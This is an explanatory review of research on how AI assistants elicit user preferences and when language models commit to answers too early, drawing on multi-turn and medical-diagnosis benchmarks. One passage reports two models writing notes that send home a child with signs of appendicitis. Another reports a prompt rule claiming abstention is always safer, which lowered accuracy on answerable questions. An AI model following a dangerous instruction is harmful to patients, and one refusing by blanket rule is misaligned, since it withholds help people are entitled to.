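The argument's fourth premise, about the errors machines make when eliciting preferences, depends on where a method gets its hypotheses, whether a later answer can overturn an earlier one, and what ends the questioning.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, May 2026) introduces CLIPR, which differs from the other systems in how it handles evidence that arrives after its initial questions. A language model first looks through examples of the choices it will face and asks the user about how the options differ. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It then makes decisions, and the user accepts each one or names a better option. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model may ask another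 question and revise the rules. It keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since its last check.

| Method | Source of hypotheses | Effect of a late answer | End of questioning in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | The model's reading of the transcript | Depends on how the model reads the whole transcript | Five minutes |
| OPEN | Ten features fixed at the start | Bayesian update of their weights | Five minutes |
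| STaR-GATE | Habits learned from simulated personas | Depends on how the model reads the whole transcript | Up to three turns |
| Funnel questions | Topics in the training profiles | Added to the profile, with earlier answers left in place | Ten questions, or a match with the true profile |
| Pep | A supplied list of dimensions | Bayesian update, including dimensions it never asked about | Five questions |
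| GUIDE | A starting list that can grow | Bayesian update, with earlier answers replayed when needed | 15 turns |
| CLIPR | Differences between example options | Can lead to new rules if decisions start to go wrong | The model's own judgment, or a maximum |
| Trained image assistant | Habits learned from hidden facts | Depends on how the model reads the whole conversation | A question limit, the model's choice or the user's |

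Most of these methods are weakest at forming hypotheses. OPEN and Pep are limited to the dimensions on their lists. CLIPR will probably miss Ana's manager as a factor if every job in its examples has the same one. GUIDE can add a dimension partway through, as GOOD can add a goal, but only if the dimension corresponds to a measured feature of the options. If the job listings don't name the manager, GUIDE will reject the manager as a dimension even after Ana mentions the problem. It would be better to find out who the manager would be.

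The Bayesian methods are clearly better at weighing late answers. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the answers come in, so early answers get no extra weight. GUIDE also keeps every reply and replays them when it generates new imaginary users. But late answers can also do harm. For two investors, the full version of GUIDE reached a low regret quickly and then fluctuated, while a version that asked only pairwise questions improved more steadily and finished lower. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late questions of a different type disturbed an estimate that was already good.

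Hyk and Saisubramanian tested whether CLIPR could recover from missing or contradictory initial rules, and it did. After the first check, though, its alarm responds only to drops in accuracy. This is a weakness, because consistently low accuracy should be at least as worrying as a drop. If the assistant misunderstands Ana from the beginning and she rejects most of its suggestions every week, accuracy stays low and the alarm may never go off.

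Most of the interviews ended at a time limit or another fixed limit, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a method can stop at the right point. The funnel method could also stop once its profile matched the true one, but this is possible only in a test, where the true profile is known. GUIDE has a proper stopping rule, which ends the interview once the ranking of options has been stable for several turns, but Tiwari and colleagues ran every method for the full 15 turns. A ranking can also be stable while leaving out the dimension that matters most, so the rule could end an interview too early.

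Pranav M R and colleagues tested letting their trained assistants decide when to stop asking questions. The assistants usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden facts, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per fact.

### What simulated users leave out

GATE, OPEN, CLIPR and the image assistant were all tested with real people. The results for STaR-GATE, funnel questions, *PrefDisco*, Pep and GUIDE came from simulated users. Simulated users make an experiment cheap and give it a known right answer. But each has a fixed profile and, when the simulation works properly, reports it accurately. The simulated film fan looks up each answer in its profile and reports no preference if the answer isn't there. The users in *PrefDisco* answer only what the model asks.

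Real people are less reliable than simulated users. The participant who wrote the rule about ".com" addresses sincerely reported a preference and then acted against it. In the study of kidney allocation, people gave different answers 6% to 20% of the time when asked about the same pair again. Ana may say "money" because it sounds respectable. Treating every answer as correct does no harm with a simulated user, but it could lead a method to badly misjudge what Ana wants.

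The questions also can't influence a fixed profile. An assistant that opened with "Would you move for $40,000?" could lower the real Ana's answer, as arbitrary numbers did with prices, but the question wouldn't affect its score with a simulated Ana whose profile is set at $60,000. These tests therefore can't distinguish an assistant that discovers preferences from one that helps create them.

They also don't cover people who don't know what they need. Bose and colleagues say the pregnant woman can't ask for a safe painkiller because she doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm the baby. But on each dimension, their simulated users either have a stated preference or have none, and the assistant only has to ask about the right dimension. The woman needs someone to ask whether she is pregnant and then tell her about the risk, just as Mulley and colleagues want doctors to explain the options before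 asking what patients prefer.

The profiles may be unrealistic. For *PrefDisco*, a language model decided which attributes were relevant to each problem. Its decisions agreed with the majority view of three human annotators 61.5% of the time, on a set in which half the attributes were supposed to be relevant. Guessing would have given about 50%. Li and colleagues found that language models with personas imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. Reasons for leaving a job may be closer to the moral questions, since people care how those reasons sound.

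A simulated user can also inflate the interviewer's score. Montazeralghaem and colleagues got better scores after training their simulated user to answer the kinds of question their method produces, even when the interviewer itself was untrained. The scores therefore partly measured how well the two models suited each other.

The image study allows a direct comparison because Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered questions for as long as they liked. They did this six times, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

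| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The training helped real people get closer matches in less time, but the advantage was smaller than in simulation. It raised the various similarity measures by 0.014 to 0.034 with people, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users. One likely reason is that people's initial requests were already fairly detailed, typically 74 words, which left less to discover.

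The simulated impatient users became more likely to quit with each question, whatever it was, but the human participants answered fewer questions with the better interviewer. The researchers suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough. Even these participants had an easier task than Ana, because they could look at the photograph throughout. Like the players who had a blueprint of their Minecraft house, they knew what they wanted and it didn't change.

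Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed changes what people want. They compared people who had answered a model's questions with people who had only written a prompt, and found that similar shares of each group said yes to each test question. This is only partly reassuring, because with 20 to 30 people writing prompts for each task, the margin of error on each share is around 20 percentage points. The interviews could also have changed many individual answers in opposite directions, leaving the shares about the same.

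## Early commitment by language models in conversation

Most of those interviews ended at a fixed limit, so they couldn't show when a language model would commit to an answer without one. Researchers study this by giving a model a task in pieces and recording when it first tries to answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations to compare how 15 models performed on the same tasks given whole and in pieces.

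"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into several messages. In one maths problem, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting arrives will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

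Another language model played the user and revealed at most one new fact per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. By that point, the tested model had all the information in the original instruction.

Laban and colleagues say in their introduction that average performance fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction at once to 65% when they got it in pieces. These can't be averages over all six kinds of task, because on two of them even the best model scored only 55 and 31 with the whole instruction. Their clearer figure is an average loss of 39%, which they calculated by comparing each model's scores under the two conditions on each kind of task and averaging the losses. When the user sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list, models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording did little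 harm.

The models became much less consistent, with an average gap of about 50 points between a model's better and worse attempts at the same instruction. Splitting an instruction into even two messages caused problems for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested this way.

Laban and colleagues also compared conversations by how early the model first tried to answer. They could do this only for programming and maths, because on the other tasks models usually answered in the first turn.

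| When the first answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The models chose when to answer, so these figures don't prove that answering early caused the failures. The rule for ending a conversation may also exaggerate the pattern. A correct first answer ended the conversation, so it would count as late if the researchers measured lateness relative to the number of turns that actually took place.

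Early attempts seem to make the final answers somewhat worse. Correct programs that models wrote over a conversation were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the whole instruction. Laban and colleagues think the models kept building on their earlier attempts, including the wrong assumptions in them. Ana's assistant might do the same with a list of vacancies sorted by salary. When she mentions her manager, it could add a column for team size without ever asking whether she needs a transfer.

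### Guesses that nobody corrects

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an early guess is a reasonable result of training. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model fills in missing details with whatever a typical user would want. The simulated user then never objects. If the model wrongly says Jay needs three hours, the user simply supplies the next fact, which the model may take as approval.

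Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from failed conversations, each paired with a single instruction that worked. One rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. This is a pragmatic reading like the ones that helped the robots in assistance games.

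| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are averages over four kinds of task. (The paper's average for GPT-5.2 with the whole instruction is 92.7, but the model's four scores average 91.1.) Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5.

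The experiment shows that the models could do much better with the same information. It doesn't test the complaint about the simulated user, because that would require a user who objects to wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last turn these users had revealed everything, and models did nearly as well when given the same pieces of information in a single list as with the original instruction.

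Guessing early makes sense if a mistake would do little harm and the user will point it out. Treating the user's next remark as agreement with the guess is harder to defend, especially with someone like Ana, who might accept a list of better-paid jobs without realising that it doesn't address what she wants.

### When the right answer is on the list

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, tested how much the timing of the user's question affects models' answers. Their benchmark, MINT, contains 1,035 medical cases divided into pieces such as symptoms, past illnesses and laboratory results. They gave the cases to 11 models in two ways. In the first, the model saw the question and the possible diagnoses at the start, was told to wait until it had enough information before answering, and could change its answer later. In the second, it received the same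 pieces in the same order but didn't see the question until the last turn.

When the question was presented first, over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. This figure seems to describe GPT-5-mini, the model whose timing Fang and colleagues examined most closely. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered before receiving any information about the patient in 99.9% of cases, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

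The table gives accuracy on the 600 cases from the largest of the five sources.

| Model | Everything at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
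| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

The question-first scores appear to leave out cases that a model never answered, which were 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Qwen2.5-3B. Asking the question last brought accuracy, averaged across all models and sources, to within about four points of the score when models received everything at once. But the top three models in the table had similar final accuracy whether the question came first or last. Their early answers would have harmed a patient only if a doctor had acted on them immediately.

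Some kinds of information prompted an answer more than others. In cases with ten turns, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75% of the time when laboratory results came in the second turn, but only 14% of the time when they came in the fifth. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the model had often answered before the fifth turn. But a precise number may also look more conclusive than it is. If Ana mentions early that she earns $8,000 less than a colleague, her assistant could easily treat that as settling the matter.

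The stronger models corrected themselves well. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of the 600 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. About 23% of its first answers were wrong, so it fixed most of its mistakes. Fang and colleagues report up to 10.6 corrections for every new error in commercial models. Small models could introduce more errors than they corrected. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, introduced errors in 16.0% of cases and corrected them in 9.6%.

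This seems to contradict Laban and colleagues, who concluded that models that take a wrong turn don't recover. But in their own figures, models that first answered in the first fifth of a programming or maths conversation still reached the correct answer about 31% of the time. The tasks also differed. In MINT, the correct diagnosis was always among the options shown, so a model could change its answer by choosing another option. A model that has guessed wrongly about a program must find the assumption behind the mistake and rewrite everything that depends on it. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference in their ranking test between choosing from a list of candidates and producing the list.

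The instructions probably mattered too. Fang and colleagues told their models to wait for enough information, while Laban and colleagues gave theirs no hint that more was coming. Newer models alone don't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### When the model has to think of the answer

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (July 2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases with no list of options and made them ask for the evidence. Each case had three rounds, covering the first appointment, the hospital tests and the detailed laboratory work that guides treatment. A model could request one item at a time, such as a scan or a genetic test, and decided when to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

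The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. Models that requested more of the available information generally scored higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't show that making a weak model request more would help, since stronger models may be better at identifying which tests matter. But many models stopped too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the last, where several requested one or two items and never received the genetic results.

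Models recovered much less often than in MINT. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 66% were still not fully right in the third. But the standard rose between rounds. A model could name the right disease in the first round and lose credit in the third for not naming the exact genetic subtype. About half of the diagnoses that started out right lost credit for this or another reason.

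Models varied widely in how often they corrected their wrong or partial first-round diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that failure to recover is not a fixed property of language models.

### When every option is wrong

Handler and colleagues made the opposite change to MINT's by removing the correct option from half of their questions. They used 500 questions from American exams and 490 from African medical schools, with half of each set altered, and models could decline to answer any question. On the African questions with no correct option, models picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time.

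An exam question implies that one of the options is right, so choosing the least bad one is partly an exam-taking habit. Even so, the assistant whose list of motives left out Ana's manager was in a similar situation.

Handler and colleagues also tested ordinary health questions. The five models committed too early on 73% to 96% of vague questions that seemed low-risk, but on only 5% to 36% of vague questions that were possibly urgent. In one low-risk example, a patient described hand tremors with no further context, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but often don't notice that information is missing.

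The two ranges measure different mistakes. For a low-risk question, any direct answer without a request for clarification counted as premature closure. For an urgent one, a model could avoid that label by sending the patient to get help, even if it asked nothing. Language models also did the labelling, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, was one of the models tested. Under OpenAI's rule, it is often right to attempt an answer to a vague, harmless question.

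The finding still matters for Ana because her request, "find me a better-paid job", looks vague and harmless and gives no sign that a wrong guess could keep her with a manager she can't stand. The apartment tasks of Li, Lin and colleagues suggest the same weakness, though there GPT-6-Astra mostly made the opposite error, intervening over an obvious gap that didn't matter. Models may respond more to how visible a gap or a danger is than to how much the answer would change the decision.

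### When two answers are right

Ana may want more money and a different manager. Similarly, a patient may have several illnesses, and a doctor who diagnoses one correctly can stop looking too soon. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients with one to four conditions. A model playing the doctor received a list of candidate conditions and an opening complaint, and could ask up to 20 questions. It then had to name every condition the patient had, without being told how many there were.

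The September 2026 study tested six models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. None identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews. Among patients with two conditions in one of the two data sources, GPT-5.6 succeeded 6% of the time by interview and 10% when given the whole record. The record contained enough information to do much better, since a simple statistical program trained on that source recovered 79% to 99% of the sets from it.

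Exact matching is a harsh standard, and models often failed it by adding a wrong condition. A separate experiment gives better evidence of how they miss a patient's second condition. Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 interview the same two-condition patients twice, starting once with findings from one condition and once with findings from the other. The model identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. The two conditions were equally severe, so the difference came from the order of the findings.

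GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of interviews when the opening symptoms fitted both conditions, compared with 37% when they fitted only the first. It named both in only 32%, up from 27%. The prompt already included an instruction not to stop at one condition, and making the model continue to 20 questions didn't solve the problem either. By the end, it had identified an average of only 1.3 of the two conditions, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

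Kesmen and colleagues suggest that a model may be treating support for one condition as evidence against the other. Ana's assistant did this in the earlier calculations, where the probabilities of her three wants added up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives money 60% and the manager 40%. Ana then says that she is paid below the market rate, which is three times as likely if she wants money. If only one want can be true, the probability of the manager falls to 18%. But being underpaid doesn't make a bad manager less of a problem. If the assistant kept a separate probability for each want, the one for her manager could stay at 40%.

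This is a sensible change whatever causes the models' errors. An assistant could also list combinations of wants, as Ma and colleagues' GOOD does with sets of goals. CLIMB can't show how often people who ask for help have two wants. A second want may also be easier to ask about than a second disease, because a question like "Is there something else you'd like to change about your work?" needs no medical knowledge.

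### Remedies for models

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Handler and colleagues added a rule telling models to abstain unless they were highly confident, on the grounds that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. On exam questions with no right option, the average rate at which models chose an option anyway fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most on the American questions, from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models' scores on the answerable questions fell by only about one point.

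A similar prompt reduced premature closure on the ordinary health questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It helped more on 191 questions that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers, but every model still answered more than half of them inappropriately. In one of these questions, the user described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home. Two models wrote the notes under both prompts. Following a bad instruction isn't quite premature closure, since a model may detect the danger and comply anyway.

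Users could also ask their question last, which worked well in MINT. Ana could describe her job, her colleagues and her week before asking for anything, but this would work only if she happened to mention her manager. In MINT, the model was given the relevant facts without having to ask for them, so the result shows the value of delaying an answer but provides little evidence about how to find out what to ask.

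Users can also restate all the facts in one message. Laban and colleagues found that repeating everything the user had said in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. Repeating it at every turn raised the score only to 65.3, and both scores were well below the 93.0 it achieved when given the whole instruction at the start. The researchers therefore advise users to ask a model that has gone wrong to summarise their requirements, then take the summary to a new conversation. Ana would have to check that the summary included what she said about her manager and left out the assistant's guesses.

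Training can reduce early commitment. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained five fairly small models in two stages. The first stage used conversations in which the assistant asked for missing details or waited until it had everything. The models learned to wait, but then tended to hold back even when they could have answered. The second stage trained each model to make its final answer in a conversation match how it behaved when given the whole problem in one message. Afterwards, on maths problems given in pieces, the models scored 92% to 100% of their original single-message level.

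That is strong evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training can't fix the problem, though it supports their view that the models already had the ability. However, every training conversation eventually included all the facts. The models learned to wait for a last fact that always came, whereas Ana's assistant may never get all the facts it needs.

In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) train a model with a reward that reflects the trade-off in choosing when to commit. The model follows a medical conversation led by someone else and must either name a diagnosis or wait. It loses points for any diagnosis in the opening stretch, even a correct one, because there is so little evidence that a right answer is mostly luck. After that, it loses points for delay and for a wrong first diagnosis, and gains points for staying right.

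The trained model is small by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters. Once it had committed, its output was wrong 16% of the time in simulated emergencies and 48% of the time in recorded practice consultations. Both error rates were lower than those of every other method compared, including prompted versions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol with extended reasoning switched off. The test sets were small, at 60 and 69 conversations.

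This reward would suit preferences poorly in one respect, because after the first diagnosis it penalizes going back to "I don't know yet" as much as a wrong diagnosis. Ana's assistant should be able to say that it was sure she wanted money but is no longer sure.

### Finding the misreading

An assistant can also repair a conversation after it has gone wrong. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) consider cases in which a misreading rules out what the user wants. In their example, a traveller says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a departure before 6. Every flight it then proposes will be wrong, however carefully it handles later answers. When the user rejects a proposal, their method, Loci, works out which earlier reading is most likely wrong.

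Let *b(x)* be the probability that the user wants *x*, given the rejection and everything recorded so far. Let *ℓ<sub>i</sub>(x)* be 1 if reading *i* is compatible with *x* and 0 if it rules *x* out. The probability that reading *i* was a mistake is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\big[1-\ell_i(x)\big]$$

Suppose Ana says of her manager, "He's not going anywhere," and the assistant records that she has no problem with him. It also takes two other remarks to mean that she doesn't care about her title. She turns down the raise it gets her, which rules out money. The assistant initially gave recognition a probability of 30% and the manager 10%, and it assumes that each of its readings is right 90% of the time.

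If she wants recognition, the assistant misread two remarks and got one right, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0027. If her manager is the problem, it misread one and got two right, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The second explanation is three times as likely as the first, so there is a 75% chance that the assistant misunderstood the remark about her manager. Each of the other two readings has a 25% chance of being wrong.

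Depending on how high this probability is, Loci keeps the reading, asks the user to confirm it, or deletes it. It can therefore bring back a want that a misreading had ruled out, but only if that want was on the original list and the user rejects something. If Ana takes the raise and thanks the assistant, for example, Loci never starts. In free conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer after a failure.

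### Are these the clinician's errors?

CLIMB's experiment with two openings is the closest match to a clinician's error. Like Meyer and colleagues' experiment with the family doctor's suggestion, it changed the early information for the same patient and found a large effect on the diagnosis. By Martínez and Martínez's standard, it doesn't settle whether the model was anchoring, because GPT-5.6 chose its own questions. Kesmen and colleagues report that these stayed close to the first condition, which also fits confirmation bias.

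Braitsch and colleagues go further and say that models fail in the same ways as novice clinicians. No novices took their test, so the comparison relies on older descriptions of human error. They had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, check 1,008 records of models' reasoning for these errors, and it found them in only 8.8%. Most of the reasoning scored well for quality even though many of the answers were wrong, so the written reasoning may not show why a model stopped asking questions.

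Other results suggest a different mechanism. Presenting all the facts in one message nearly restored the models' scores, but a misleading detail still threw off Al Essa and colleagues' students when they had complete written cases in front of them. A model's earlier answers also remain in the text it reads before each new reply, which is why starting a new conversation can help, whereas a doctor can't clear a first impression so easily. When Laban and colleagues had models summarise documents that arrived over eight turns, the final summaries cited documents from the last turn far more than those from the second or third, which is the reverse of anchoring. Tests of clinical error are therefore useful for finding these failures in models, but the resemblance to clinical error is a weak guide to fixing them.

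The medical tests also didn't examine wants, since every patient had a fixed condition and a correct answer that the researchers knew. Laban and colleagues' study is closer to preference elicitation in one respect, because what the model had to find out was what the user wanted it to produce. Models answered too early in both settings, which suggests a general habit that would probably show up with Ana too. But the users in Laban and colleagues' study knew exactly what they wanted and eventually said all of it.

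For Ana, the most relevant studies are those in which the model had to ask for the evidence, because her assistant won't be given the decisive fact on a schedule the way the models in MINT were. In CLIMB and the cancer cases, a model that didn't ask the right question usually never learned the answer, and even the best models had their worst results there.
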